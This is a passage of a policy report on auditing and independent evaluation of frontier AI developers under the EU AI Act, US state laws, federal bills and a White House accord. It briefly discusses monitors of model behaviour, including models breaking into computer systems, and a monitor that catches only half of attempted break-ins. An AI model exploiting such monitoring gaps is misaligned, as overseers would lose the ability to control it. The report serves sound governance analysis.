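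This staged process would work best if evaluators could contact the board without the executive's permission and if everyone agreed on deadlines in advance. Otherwise, an executive could keep a concern at the first stage for months by promising that a repair was nearly ready. The effectiveness of the final stage would depend on the authority of the government body that received the concern. CAISI, for example, could understand a report about a faulty monitor but could not order a company to fix the monitor.

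The developer would also have to publish a response saying which recommendations it would adopt and how, and then regular progress reports. OpenAI has already done part of this voluntarily, in its reply to the outside reviewers of gpt-oss. An embedded evaluator would still be inside the company and could check whether it had done what it said.

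## What laws and the White House accord require to be reported and audited

OpenAI voluntarily signed its November agreements with outside assessors, and Anthropic's board can rewrite the policy behind its risk reports. Laws are harder for a company to change. The European Union and several American states have passed laws that require developers of the most advanced models to report on risks or undergo audits. Six companies have made similar promises in a voluntary accord with the White House.

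### Compliance and safety

A company can pass a compliance audit, which checks whether it followed its own safety framework, and still fail a safety assessment, which checks whether its models are safe enough.

Suppose a company's framework requires staff to send each new model 1,000 requests for help with biological weapons, in English, and to add safeguards if it answers more than 5% of them. The model answers 20, or 2%, and the company releases it. An auditor finds that staff ran the test on time, counted correctly and got the required signatures, so the company passes the audit. A safety assessor then translates the same requests into other languages, and the model answers 400 of them, which shows that the framework was too weak even though the company followed it.

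A company can also break its rules with little added risk, as Anthropic said of the tests it finished late in 2024.

Compliance audits need less expert judgement than safety assessments, and they can catch a company that quietly skips a test. But a company that expects auditors to hold it to its own rules has a reason to make those rules easy to meet. Ziosi and colleagues also warn that developers' safety practices often don't match established risk management methods and may undermine them.

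### The European Union's model reports

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations poses this risk. Companies can meet these duties by following a Code of Practice or, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), by other appropriate means. The Code's rules on severe risks are in the *Safety & Security Chapter*. The Future of Life Institute's online copy of the chapter includes a statement by the independent experts who led the drafting. These experts assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have these duties.

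Under the Code, a company sends a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees these rules, by the time it releases a model. The report must include all test results relevant to severe risks, with at least five randomly chosen examples from each relevant test. The company must explain why it considers the risks acceptable and what would make that explanation invalid. It must also describe how it decided to go ahead, and whether and how outside evaluators influenced the decision. OpenAI's account of the Astra release left much of this out.

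The AI Office gets the report without redactions, except any that national security law requires. But the company doesn't need the office's approval to release the model. If the office thinks the company is acting in good faith, the company can send a shorter interim report first and the full one up to 15 business days later, when the public could already have been using the model for three weeks.

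The company must update the report if something seriously undermines its case, such as a major incident. It must also update the report on its most capable models at least every six months, with a few exceptions, such as when a model hasn't changed.

The Code also requires companies to review their frameworks at least once a year for "adherence" (whether the company followed its framework) and "adequacy" (whether the framework suits the risks of its models). In the invented case, a good adequacy review would have caught the English-only test. But the company carries out both reviews itself, and the people who designed the test may not notice what it lacks.

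According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), companies must have qualified independent evaluators assess each model unless they have already shown that it is comparably safe or can't find evaluators after reasonable efforts. A company that relies on either exception has to justify it in the Model Report. The second exception could become a common excuse, because few groups can test models for dangerous biological capabilities, and a company that allows only five days for testing will find even fewer. The AI Office could discourage this by asking when the company started looking for evaluators.

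After releasing a model, companies must normally give some outside evaluators free access to it, including a version with the fewest safeguards. Companies can't retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, and normally can't delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days. These requirements give evaluators much more freedom than the contract terms OpenAI published in 2025.

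The Code also covers who inside the company learns about risks. One way to comply is to have a board committee oversee risk management and to assign risk monitoring to an executive who does not also run research or product development. Someone else, such as the head of internal audit, tells the board whether the process is adequate. This is close to Jonas Schuett's proposal for internal auditors at AI companies.

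### What the European Commission can do

Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties by demanding information, gaining access to models and having them recalled. Article 92 of the AI Act lets it evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can use this power to investigate a systemic risk, or to judge compliance when the company's information is not enough. Under Article 101, it can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

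Under Article 90, a scientific panel of independent experts can alert the AI Office if the panel has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete risk at European level. The Commission may then investigate, but it doesn't have to.

UK AISI and CAISI have no powers comparable to the AI Office's, but the AI Office is more likely to be short of staff than of powers. It needs people who can recognise a badly designed test, because without them even an unredacted report is of little use. The experts who led the drafting wanted its safety unit to grow to 100 people, and worried that nobody there had the job of following the latest AI research. According to the Future of Life Institute, they pointed out that UK AISI had hired leading specialists from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind despite having no regulation to enforce.

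### American state laws and federal bills

American legislators are interested in independent verification organisations, expert bodies that a government licenses to check AI systems. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) compares the laws and bills on such checks. The table adds two laws that rely mainly on developers' own reports.

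| Law or bill | What it requires of large developers | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Summaries of risk from internal use, normally every three months | No outside auditor required |
| New York RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | A published framework, and reports of serious incidents within 72 hours | No outside auditor required |
| California SB 813, enacted September 2026 | Nothing | Verifiers designated by the state, if a company chooses to hire one |
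| Illinois SB 315, enacted July 2026 | An audit every year from 2028 | A competent and financially independent auditor |
| FRONTIER AI Act, introduced in Congress July 2026 | An assessment every six months | A verifier licensed through the Department of Commerce |

Under SB 53, large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. They must do this every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they give the office in writing. The requirement covers dangers that reports tied to a model's release can miss, such as those from the unreleased OpenAI model in the Hugging Face break-in.

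But the office receives only the company's own summary, and SB 53 gives it no power to test a model or stop its use. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a company's failure to follow its own framework. The law gives the state no equally direct way to challenge a weak framework that the company follows.

New York's RAISE Act is similar to California's law but has a shorter deadline for reporting incidents. California generally allows 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. New York's reports will go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

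California's SB 813 addresses the quality of verifiers by letting organisations apply to the state's Government Operations Agency for designation. Applicants must demonstrate their expertise, independence and documented methods. Developers don't have to hire a designated verifier, but designation could still matter if insurers or large customers start asking for a designated verifier's report. A companion law, AB 1405, requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029.

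Connecticut gives companies a more direct reason to volunteer. Under its pilot programme, which allows up to five approved verifiers, a company that passes can use the result as supporting evidence in civil cases. This could attract companies worried about lawsuits, but it also gives them a reason to look for a lenient verifier.

Unlike California, Illinois requires audits, but according to Kalkar and colleagues it doesn't specify a body to decide who is qualified to do them. A developer could partly fill this gap by choosing a verifier that California has designated. Kalkar and colleagues describe the Illinois audits as being for "catastrophic risk assessments". An auditor could satisfy that description by checking the developer's assessment or by making a new one, but only a new assessment would be likely to reveal a danger that the developer never considered.

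The FRONTIER AI Act would require very large developers to undergo assessments by licensed verifiers, who would check whether the developers are reducing catastrophic risks. This is closer to a safety assessment than to a compliance audit. CAISI would develop evaluation standards.

The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, an earlier proposal by members of Congress Obernolte and Trahan, is still a discussion draft. It would have CAISI license most of the verifiers and would override some state AI laws. It would also protect verifiers from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct. This would let a small non-profit criticise a rich developer without risking bankruptcy, but it would also protect careless verifiers.

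Both proposals would put licensing in the Commerce Department, whose secretary used CAISI's DeepSeek evaluation to promote American AI. A verifier that repeatedly found American models unsafe might reasonably worry about losing its licence. An independent appeals process would help ease that concern.

### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes its main terms. Each company promised to have:

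- internal controls that monitor its models' abilities and behaviour, including whether they break into computer systems
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work and makes sure problems get fixed
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that also checks the controls
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from the company's teams and the auditors, and makes sure problems get fixed

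The last promise could improve how findings reach directors. At OpenAI, directors have no guarantee of seeing every report, and at Anthropic they usually hear about findings after the decision has been made. An auditor who reports to a board committee can warn directors about a fault that the chief executive would prefer to play down.

But the audit is mostly a compliance check, because the accord's test is whether controls are "operating as intended". A monitor designed to catch half of all attempted break-ins is operating as intended if it catches half, and an auditor could approve it without asking whether half is enough.

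The accord also doesn't create a common government-appointed auditor or specify a testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. The companies will meet to develop standards themselves, and each can choose its own auditor. The four promises don't include sending the findings to the government or the public, so a minister or regulator might not learn what an alarming audit found unless the company decided to share it.

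Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) says it has no formal enforcement mechanism. The law firm also notes that the Federal Trade Commission is investigating several AI companies for possible unfair or deceptive practices. A company that advertised an audit it had never commissioned might therefore face legal action under existing law, even though the accord is voluntary.

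On December 3, officials and the companies agreed on some dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies are to form their internal teams and hire auditors by December 31, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by January 31, 2027. They will also "aim" to have their board committees meet by then to review compliance. The auditors may therefore start a month before the standards they need are ready. They could use that month to criticise the drafts, which would be more useful than checking compliance with them afterwards.

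The signatories accepted that turning these steps into law may eventually make sense. The administration's Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials, was created on October 4 and is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). That deadline is around when the minimum standards are due.

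Kalkar and colleagues object to letting companies choose and pay their auditors. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid agencies to rate their securities, and a bank that didn't get the top rating from one agency could try another. Many risky mortgage securities got top ratings as a result. Kalkar and colleagues want a law that makes companies pay into a fund and has a separate administrator choose the verifier. The Gujarat experiment supports this, though it did not test a central fund on its own.

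They also want verifiers to be able to report that they had too little evidence to reach a conclusion. This would be a valuable addition to the accord because a company could no longer withhold its records and then treat the auditor's failure to find a fault as a pass.

### Who decides which risks matter

Kalkar and colleagues argue that legislators should set the criteria for which risks warrant regulation, such as how severe and reversible a harm is, and that verifiers should only apply them. Regulators and courts would then treat the verifiers' findings as evidence and decide what to do about them.

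If evaluators chose the risks, they might focus on those that worry people in their small field or that they know how to test. They would also be making a value judgement for the public without having been elected. Ohio's proposed HB 628 would allow this to some extent by letting verifiers choose which risks to assess.

Legislators may not know about a new danger until an evaluator finds it. A verifier who tests only for the risks listed in a law could miss a new kind of misbehaviour, or see it and have nowhere to report it. The EU Code partly addresses this by requiring open-ended tests for unexpected behaviour. American laws could do the same, and let verifiers report whatever they find without having to decide whether it calls for regulation.

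Kalkar and colleagues' other main objection is that American designs concentrate on large developers and catastrophic risks. The same model might draft emails at one company and screen job applicants at another, and perhaps only the second use needs an independent check. The employer would learn little from an audit of the developer about whether the screening was fair. A draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress would have the government act only on an imminent risk of at least 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. If a hiring tool wrongly rejected 2% of a million applicants, 20,000 people could lose a chance at a job, and the harm would not come near that threshold.

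Checking everyday uses would require information from both the developer and the organisation using the model. Michigan's unemployment agency, for example, relied on an outside company for data about its automated system. The agency did not answer the state auditor's data requests fully and on time, which delayed later audits. Kalkar and colleagues therefore want developers to be required to share information with verifiers who examine their customers' systems.

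Kalkar and colleagues have a stake in a wider remit, since two of them run an initiative that tests AI in everyday use. There is also a good case for starting with the largest developers, because qualified evaluators are scarce and a catastrophe could harm people who never used the model. Laws already cover some everyday harms, such as discrimination in hiring, and Kalkar and colleagues accept that existing rules are sometimes enough. Connecticut's pilot is an inexpensive way to test how well independent checks work beyond the largest developers, because its verifiers assess AI systems in use against risks the state chose.
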